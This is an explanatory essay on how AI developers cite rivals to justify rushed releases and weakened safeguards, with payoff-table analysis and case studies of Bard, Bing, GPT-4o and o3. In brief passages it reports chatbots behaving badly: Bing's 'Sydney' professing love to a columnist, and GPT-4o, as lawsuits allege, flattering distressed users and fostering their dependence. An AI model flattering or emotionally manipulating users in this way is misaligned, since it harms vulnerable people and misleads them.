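# Competitors as a reason for faster AI releases and weaker safeguards

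## What developers claim when they point to rivals

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When these companies launch a model early, shorten its testing or relax a safety rule, they often cite their competitors as the reason. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew a promise to keep its own models' risks acceptably low whatever other developers did, and described the change as "driven by a collective action problem". The reasoning dates back to at least 2019, when *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield) warned that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. All three researchers were then at OpenAI.

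Developers who point to rivals can be making quite different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets from the laboratory to its users.

### From training to general availability

A developer first trains a model on very large collections of data, which takes weeks or months of computing. Staff and outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities and for ways around its restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies typically plan tests during training, before release and after it. A period of limited access may follow, in which chosen testers or partners use the model. At general availability, any customer can use it. Some developers instead publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download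 and run. Developers cannot recall these open-weight models.

Under pressure from a rival, a developer may launch sooner by cutting its tests short, skipping the period of limited access, or bringing forward the announcement of a model that was ready anyway. The public sees the same early date in each case, but the effect on safety may range from none to serious harm.

Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk: misuse filters, monitoring, access limits, and protection of the model's parameters (its "weights") against theft. Developers layer them so that one failure does not leave the model unprotected, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such a policy.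 The earliest policy dates from September 2023. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two tiers. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires adequate safeguards during development as well. OpenAI judges whether help is meaningful by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. It is therefore measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The choice of baseline matters because a model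 that adds a good deal to the tools of 2021 may add very little to a rival's model already on sale.

Test results often leave room for judgement. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's practice was to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it, and it handled Claude Opus 4 this way. A company in a hurry could instead assume that such a model was below the threshold. The law does not yet prevent this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the thresholds they must describe are their own.

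### Three claims

The simplest claim developers make is that a rival's launch made them release sooner. A rival's launch is a reason to hurry only if releasing later would put the developer at a disadvantage, and it might not. Askell and colleagues point out that a late entrant can copy the front-runner's research, learn from the market's reaction and wait for clearer regulation, and they cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

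A different claim is that a rival's weaker safeguards make a developer's own useless or too burdensome. The two possibilities need separate evidence. Safeguards are useless if someone refused by one model can get the same help from another, which depends on whether the rival's model is as capable in the dangerous field and as easy to reach. They are too burdensome if they work but lose the company more time or business than it will accept. A company gains little by dropping a useless safeguard that imposes little burden.

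The most ambitious claim is that a careful developer must stay at the frontier, because a company that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI. Anthropic calls this hoped-for influence a race to the top, in which a leading company's good practice pushes rivals to match it. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards in turn to avoid falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), grants that a company that is not leading can still improve its rivals' practice to some extent, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The second concession also bears on the timing claim, because a developer that stays ahead for the sake of safety produces launches that its rivals then cite as their reason to hurry.

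Companies rarely separate these claims. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 policy text that if one developer paused alone, the developers of the least protected models would set the pace for the field, and careful companies could no longer do useful safety research. The first point is about how rivals' safeguards affect the value of a company's own restraint. The second is the frontier claim, which a reader can doubt while accepting the first, especially since Amodei concedes that followers keep some influence.

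### Explanation and justification

Each claim can also explain what caused a decision, argue that the decision was right, or both. For example, "We released in March because they released in February" may be an explanation, a justification, or both. A company can be truthful about the cause and still have acted badly. A release may also do more good than harm even if the rival the company cites had no part in the decision.

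Critics of the companies often agree that competition puts pressure on safety but dispute how far that excuses the companies' decisions. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", in an interview for Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* in March 2026. He blamed the labs for those incentives because, in his account, they had spent years stalling binding rules. This criticism applies more strongly to a company that lobbied against regulation than to one that asked for it and did not get it. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, but also that this is technology "we are choosing to build".

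Rivalry only partly explains weaker safeguards. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for unsafe products. When a developer blames competition for a weaker safeguard, it leaves out that nothing else made the weaker safeguard expensive.

### Two payoff tables

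In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. Being careful means keeping up an acceptable level of work on safety, and the two may still compete in everything else. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

**Haste always pays (Prisoner's Dilemma)**

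| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. The payoffs could instead be 4 each for two careful developers and only 3 for one that rushes past a careful rival, perhaps because the one that rushes fears an accident that would ruin it too.

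**Care is stable if each trusts the other (Stag Hunt)**

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is hasty** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this case, each side does best by matching its rival, taking care if the rival is careful and rushing if the rival rushes. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is one, because the dangers are so great that each side does better if both hold back.

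Askell and colleagues give the condition for care in terms of *p*, the probability that A assigns to B being careful. In the Stag Hunt, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from haste. Care is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. If the payoff from being careful alone were 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed two thirds, so a developer that sincerely wants to be careful may still hurry when it has much to lose by being the only one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from care and 2 + 2*p* from haste, so haste is better by one point however much A trusts B. Care can become the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through a fine, liability for harm or an enforceable agreement.

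This gives a way to examine some version of a claim AI executives often make, that they would slow down if others did. A company in a Stag Hunt would do so, but a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would speed up once its rival slowed, because its payoff would be 4 rather than 3. It could honestly say only that it would accept a rule binding everyone, since each company gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if neither does.

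At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that, but added that "an enforceable agreement" was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Hassabis's answer fits the Stag Hunt. Amodei's preference fits either table, because in both the firms do better if all are careful than if all rush, and his worry about enforcement makes most sense if he suspects that somebody would cheat. Neither statement proves that a firm would slow down if its rivals did, because a company that meant to race ahead would also gain by promising to reciprocate.

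Journalists tend to use the more pessimistic label. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" on the ground that a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. But slowing alone yields 1, the worst result, in both tables, so that risk is not enough to justify the label. A lab would also have to press on even if it knew its rivals had slowed.

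Whether a company would stop if its rival did may depend on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each profit from advancing their own technology and lose from the other's advance, while development raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When it is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. A sequel, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again, and examines when they will "pace the frontier", the phrase developers used in 2026 for slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. At low risk only racing is stable, at intermediate risk both racing and pacing are, and at high risk only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain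 when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. These results concern two idealised firms that count only their own lost profits, but they suggest that a company could move from one table to the other as its estimate of the danger rises.

There may also be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 each per round, and two who both play safe earn only 1 each, so without risk both would prefer the unsafe race. Over a whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping the risk they have built up. Playing safe together is therefore better only when that risk exceeds about 13 per cent. A developer that puts the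 risk well below such a level would choose the unsafe race for everyone, so its rivals are not forcing it to take part.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the tables are simplified. Companies can take more or less care, and they cannot always tell how careful a rival is being. They also interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate. A table with a single round therefore probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

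### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow, from 2023 to late 2026, all face the same four questions.

1. Did the rival's act come first? A launch cannot be a response to something that had not happened, though a company may act on a rumour or a forecast.
2. Did the developer's own schedule change? This takes evidence of an earlier plan, such as an internal target date. Without it, two launches in one week may be a coincidence.
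3. Did testing or safeguards change? A company that moves its date and completes every planned test has made a commercial decision. One that drops a test has passed some of the cost of competing on to the public.
4. Was the public safer than if the developer had waited? This is the question of justification, and it turns on a counterfactual, what would have happened had the developer acted differently. "Waited" has to mean something definite, such as another month of testing. If the rival's model is on the market in either case, the comparison is between a world with that model alone and a world with both.

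## Microsoft and Google's chatbot launches in early 2023

In autumn 2022, Google would not release LaMDA, a conversational AI model it had announced the year before, to the public. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press in a November interview that Google did not want people to produce material "en masse without any controls" and that it would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that". Anthropic also chose to hold back its first model that year. Four weeks after the interview, on 30 November, OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection. Millions of people had tried it by February 2023, when *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reported Ghahramani's remarks alongside ChatGPT's success.

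At a company meeting in December, a Google employee asked whether holding back LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report summarised by Entrepreneur. Gizmodo's report on the same meeting said that Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared Google would lose the trust people had in its other products if a chatbot made mistakes.

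Ghahramani and Dean both defended caution, but a rival's launch affects their reasons differently. If a chatbot is too unreliable for the public, OpenAI's release of its own does not make it more reliable. A company that worries mainly about its reputation, however, may well change its mind after such a launch, because users are growing used to chatbots that make mistakes and the company has begun to look slow. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* attributed Google's restraint to concern for its business, reputation and customers. Google's conduct over the next few months fits that explanation better than Ghahramani's.

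### Google's "code red"

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, as OpenAI would over its own rivals in 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held meetings on AI strategy and called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to a New York Times report summarized in Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Google planned to unveil at least 20 AI products in 2023, and managers asked the LaMDA team to prioritize a ChatGPT competitor, according to Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot*. Wired, which spoke to more than 50 current and former employees, reported in 2025 that the team had 100 days to build it. Sissie Hsiao, who then ran Google's chatbot, told Wired that the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", as quoted by Quartz.

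Google was still cautious in public. That same month, James Manyika, a senior vice president at the company, told a conference that these technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

The code red made Google more willing to take risks, as well as changing its priorities. The evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in April 2023 and summarised in Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which reviewed new products for possible harm. She told the group that it might have to compromise to speed up the launch of the chatbot Bard, and release it even though parts of it had not met some of the company's quality thresholds. One employee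 told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". Pichai did call Bard "experimental" when he announced it, but the word also fairly described an unfinished product, so it doesn't establish the leaders' motive.

### Microsoft's hurry began before ChatGPT

Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and announced a further $10 billion in January 2023. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes a recording of John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, speaking to the ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Montgomery told the team that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers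 "at a very high speed". He said that because of this pressure, much of the team would move elsewhere in the company.

The team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. When one member asked Montgomery to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same". Platformer reports that the meeting took place after the reorganisation and about five months before Microsoft closed the team on 6 March 2023. The meeting was therefore almost certainly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had no public chatbot at the time either.

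In 2022 the team's researchers tested an earlier product, Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text. They found that a prompt naming an artist and a medium could produce images almost impossible to tell from that artist's work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace to sell the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

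### Two announcements in two days

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) wrote that "trusted testers" would use it first and the public would follow "in the coming weeks". Google chose a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power, so that it could reach more users and gather more feedback. Pichai promised to be "bold and responsible" and did not mention ChatGPT or Microsoft.

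Microsoft presented its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, the next day. Nadella said at the event that the "race starts today" and that "we're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). In an interview with The Verge that week, he called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would come out and show that it could dance. "And I want people to know that we made them dance," he added (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

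Microsoft also claimed to have prepared carefully. Its launch post, *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge* (2023), described safeguards against harmful content that it had built with OpenAI, and a "yearslong effort" to make its AI systems "responsible by design". It opened Bing to a limited group and set up a waiting list, but planned to admit millions of people within weeks. Both companies thus kept a short period of limited access, which a developer in a hurry might have skipped.

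Google was embarrassed first, when its promotional material for Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. Reuters was the first to point out the error, according to Khaosod English's *AI Search Engines Can Now Chat With Us, but Glitches Abound* (2023). Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $100 billion in market value. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake". The error is evidence that Google rushed the announcement, since anyone there could have checked the claim, but it shows little about how the company tested the model.

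Bing's failure bears more directly on safeguards. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), Microsoft told Roose that he had simply used it for too long and that it was meant for shorter exchanges. If so, Microsoft had released a product that allowed conversations it was not designed for, when limiting their length would have been an easy precaution.

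### The review of Bard

Google opened Bard to the public in March. According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former employees, saw internal documents, and found that Google had asked staff for feedback on Bard and mostly ignored it. One employee wrote that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch". The responsible innovation group submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, but Gennai overruled it.

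Google said in its defence that Gennai had not acted alone. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* includes the company's response to the same investigation. Google said a group of senior leaders had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Companies sometimes have good reason to overrule their reviewers, who may be asked only about the risks of launching and not about the disadvantages of delay. But the defence would be more convincing if Google had shown which of the reviewers' objections the extra guardrails addressed.

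Fox Business' *Former Google employee* gives a harsher account, in which an unnamed former senior employee alleges that the reviewers called the model unsafe and that Gennai edited their responses before passing the product up to leadership. If that is true, the leaders who approved the launch may not have known how strongly the reviewers objected. But the allegation comes from one anonymous person, whereas Bloomberg had several sources for the overruled evaluation, and Google defended the decision to go ahead in its reply.

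### How far rivals changed each company's plans

Google clearly changed pace after ChatGPT. Its executives were defending their restraint in November, and by January a team had orders to produce a competitor. It is much less clear how much sooner Bard came out as a result, because none of these accounts gives an earlier planned release date. Even while urging caution in December, Dean said that Google was "absolutely looking" to put such models into products.

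How much Microsoft influenced the timing of Bard is also uncertain. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* says that Google "rushed" to introduce Bard one day before Microsoft's planned event. Google may have wanted to announce first, and after Microsoft's January investment in OpenAI, it had reason to expect an OpenAI-powered Bing. But Google's code red was already two months old, and only the closeness of the dates suggests that Google moved its announcement because of Microsoft.

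Montgomery's recording shows that Microsoft's leaders were demanding speed before ChatGPT became popular, so its success can at most have added to their hurry. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) said that ChatGPT's popularity was "rushing" Bard, Bing and the Chinese company Baidu's Ernie Bot to market. That may fully explain the rush to release Bard.

Safeguards suffered at both companies. Google launched its chatbot despite an unfavourable verdict from its own review. Microsoft reduced the number of staff whose job was to raise objections, and Montgomery gave the demand for speed as the reason, which is unusually direct evidence of cause. It is harder to establish how the reduction affected Bing's users. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules, and said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its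 principles into practice. Platformer does not identify any test of the Bing chatbot that the company dropped.

The public would probably have been a little safer if Microsoft and Google had waited, say, another three months. ChatGPT would still have been on the market, and it too gave false answers, so Bard and Bing added little risk. Google's errors were more serious than a start-up's because it handled about 93 per cent of the world's searches and people were used to trusting the results. The companies' best argument for launching early was that they needed real users to find the faults. Roose did find one, but during the limited preview, which suggests that a small group of testers was enough and that Microsoft did not need to plan for millions of users within weeks.

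### Whether either company was forced

Google has a better claim than Microsoft to have been forced to launch, since it was holding back when a rival moved, but that claim depends on how much it would have lost by waiting. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien at the time that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, out of date and expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business. Others disagreed, and Google's leaders could not know who was right. But in the autumn of 2023, Nadella testified in the American government's antitrust case against Google that AI would give newcomers to search no advantage, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft CEO*. Microsoft stood to gain from portraying Google as unbeatable, so his testimony deserves somewhat less weight. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023)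 reports that he also came to describe his February challenge as "exuberance".

Google had a dominant business, its own model and ample money. It could have worked on Bard for a few more months. The delay would have brought some bad press and a lower share price, but Google suffered both anyway. Its leaders were under pressure, but they were choosing between a commercial risk to the company and the risks their own reviewers had described.

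Microsoft can hardly claim that it was forced to rush. It had slightly over 3 per cent of the search market and told investors that each further percentage point taken from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Unlike Google, it had little to lose from a chatbot that gave wrong answers. In the payoff tables above, it resembles the developer that gains by rushing while its rival is careful, and Nadella openly welcomed the prospect of Google responding. Microsoft had also paid for much of the work at OpenAI, whose launch had first alarmed Google.

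None of this makes the Bing launch wrong. Customers usually benefit when a dominant company is challenged, and in October 2023 Meyer (2023) judged in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* that the gamble seemed to be paying off for Microsoft. But these are reasons to choose to compete, and they don't show that Microsoft had to. Montgomery may sincerely have felt that he had no choice when he broke up the ethics team, but the pressure he described to its members came from Microsoft's own chief executive and chief technology officer.

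## OpenAI's launches after moves by Google and DeepSeek, 2024 and 2025

On 14 March 2024, Google announced that I/O, its annual developer conference, would open on 14 May. In *Tune in for Google I/O on May 14*, Banks (2024) promised news about Gemini, by then Google's main family of AI models. So competitors had two months' notice of Google's next big publicity event.

On Friday 10 May 2024, OpenAI said it would present updates to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in a livestream the following Monday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Announce ChatGPT Product Updates Via Livestream Monday* (2024). 9to5Google (2024) noted that the livestream was scheduled exactly 24 hours before Google's keynote. On 13 May, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a single model that handles text, images and speech, and released its text and image features. OpenAI said the model's speech presented "novel risks" and held it back for further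 work.

### Why OpenAI chose 13 May

For *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees, who spoke anonymously. The employees said OpenAI knew that Google would use I/O to tease a powerful model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. According to them, OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before to draw attention away from Google's model and avoid any impression that Google was pulling ahead. OpenAI replied that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

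That reply is hard to believe. Safety and readiness might explain a mid-May launch, but not one the day before a rival's long-advertised keynote.

It is harder to say how far the date moved, because that depends on what OpenAI had planned before. Two lawsuits allege that it moved a long way. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of moving up the deadline to compete with Google, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of another user, Alice Carrier, lawyers allege that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for later in 2024, after rigorous testing, and that Altman scrapped the plan when he learned of Google's event. The lawyers cite press reports for many of their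 other claims but give no source for this one.

By April, OpenAI staff were expecting a tight schedule, according to a July 2024 Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI's leaders had therefore probably chosen a launch date soon after Google's announcement in March. This is consistent with the lawyers' account, but also with OpenAI having always planned a spring launch and picked the day that would hurt Google most.

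### One week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework's tests look for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet the May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

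The Post's sources said the testing lasted one week, while a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said it lasted nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. The latter source said that the safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed launches at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

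A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that it had "squeezed" them. In April he and the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. His team rehearsed the tests for several weeks and had human evaluators ready in different cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

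The fallback plan was a real safeguard because it let OpenAI keep its date without launching a model that had failed testing. But it would have worked only if the tests found any problem in time, and Kahn and colleagues' sources said OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the tests by 13 May. The safety team had reached a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

Other testing lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. They worked in four phases, starting with ten people on unfinished versions and ending with 65 who tried the voice mode in OpenAI's phone app. OpenAI had not yet released that voice mode to the public, so this work could reasonably continue after the launch. But the tests that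 OpenAI squeezed into about a week were the ones that determined, under its own rules, whether it could release the model.

Those rules allowed a release only if the model scored "medium" or lower in every risk category. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium", just above "low", for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a researcher found after the launch that the model might be "high", which would have barred its release. OpenAI said that a flaw in the later tests had produced the higher rating. OpenAI may well be right, but a company should settle such a disagreement before a launch, and it had left itself almost no time to do so.

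### What a later launch would have changed

The lawsuits link the rushed testing to users' deaths. The Raine family's complaint alleges that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible". OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

The evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing gives the families' case only limited support. The tests that the Post described were for catastrophic risks, whereas the families complain that the chatbot flattered distressed users and encouraged them to depend on it. Carrier's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing an update it made in April 2025, almost a year after the launch. The lawyers also quote a tester who called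 the cut in testing time "reckless", and present the remark as a comment on GPT-4o, but it comes from an April 2025 Financial Times article about later models. Another month of testing in 2024 might have revealed how the model behaved in long, emotional conversations, but only if OpenAI had chosen to test for that.

The launch probably added little catastrophic risk. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o only matched its previous model, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code. Many employees expected it to pass the tests but complained that OpenAI had treated them as an afterthought. Still, OpenAI would have lost little except some publicity by waiting a month. Google was about to preview its new model, not sell it, so OpenAI could not argue that the public would face the same risks anyway.

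OpenAI almost certainly chose GPT-4o's launch date to get ahead of Google's conference, and that shortened the tests. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have tested the model properly without the conference. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates.

OpenAI hurried again that September, with no rival's event to beat. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed to release o1, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it. The source said he mainly wanted to show potential investors that OpenAI's models were still ahead of its competitors'. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and staff were still refining its answers after the launch, which OpenAI normally finishes doing before release. Two members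 of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release as an example of rigorous evaluation. If the source is right about Altman's motive, the need to show investors a lead over competitors can give a company a reason to hurry, whatever its rivals are doing at the time.

### Altman's reply to DeepSeek

In January 2025 Altman said that a competitor would speed up OpenAI's releases. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 and cost far less to use. Share prices of American technology companies fell sharply on 27 January, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for the American industry. That night, according to The Hill, Altman wrote on X that R1 was "an impressive model", that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases".

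Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Altman Promises 'Much Better' Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took Altman's response to DeepSeek to mean that OpenAI would fast-track some products. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that he might have meant o3, the successor to o1 that OpenAI had already unveiled.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 and a smaller version, o3-mini. It plans to release o3-mini around the end of January and o3 soon afterwards. |
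| 17 January 2025 | Altman says that o3-mini is final and will come out in about two weeks. |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. |
| 27 January | Altman promises to "pull up some releases". |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini. |
| 2 February | OpenAI releases deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. |
| 27 February | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5. |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3. |

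DeepSeek's R1 changed neither the release date of OpenAI's o3-mini nor the testing of the version that OpenAI had finalised. OpenAI released the model at the end of January, as it had planned in December, and exactly two weeks after Altman had said it would take about two weeks. Outside safety researchers had finished their work on o3-mini before R1 appeared. Anyone who saw only Altman's later post, four days before the launch, and the launch itself would naturally have concluded that DeepSeek had caused the release.

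OpenAI released the full o3 later than planned. Altman said in February that the company would not release it as a separate product, but he reversed that decision in April.

That leaves deep research and GPT-4.5 as candidates for an earlier release. OpenAI had given no public date for either before R1 appeared, so there is no planned date to compare with their launches. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the company must have started work on it long before January, but it could still have brought the launch forward by a few weeks. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had done extensive safety evaluations and found no significant increase in risk compared with existing models. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI cut the tests short because of DeepSeek.

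Altman may have moved up a release the public didn't know about. But he wrote on a day when investors were wondering whether American AI companies had lost their lead, and promising to move faster was an easy way to reassure them. A company can therefore exaggerate a rival's influence on its plans as well as deny it.

### From six months to days

On 10 April 2025, six days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had drastically cut the time it gave people to test new models. The newspaper spoke to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Testers had only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure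 as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The sources also described the tests as less thorough than before. ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) summarised their complaint as too little time and too few resources for finding and reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the testing of GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

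According to City AM's summary, OpenAI replied that it still gave priority to safety and that it now relied on automated tools and on tests of "near final" models. Both points are partly persuasive, because software can run in hours a set of questions that would take human testers weeks, and a company can do much of its testing before a model is quite finished. GPT-4 is also a demanding standard of comparison because it was much more capable than any earlier OpenAI model. Its testers had to work out what to look for, and later testers could reuse much of what they learned.

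But automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of. People took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, and newer models could also have unfamiliar ones. Tests on a nearly finished model may also miss changes made by the last stage of training. OpenAI could have answered both objections by publishing how long each kind of test took and which version of the model it covered.

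The eight sources are better evidence that testing was shortened than of why it was. Testers know how long they had, and eight people agreeing is strong support. They said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, but testers do not usually set release dates or attend the meetings where those dates are decided. None of the summaries of the report links the shorter testing to a particular launch by any of these rivals.

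Competition also only partly explains the late testing of o3. OpenAI had shown the model in December, almost four months before the launch, and kept changing it during that time, which helps to explain why testers saw the later versions only shortly before release. Even so, OpenAI could have allowed a few more weeks for tests once a model was finished. It had already delayed o3 by two months or more for other reasons, while DeepSeek, Google and xAI were all releasing strong models.

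The law did not require more time either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law obliged the companies to tell the public what their models could do. "And they're all in a rush," he said. Five days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework that allowed it to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections.

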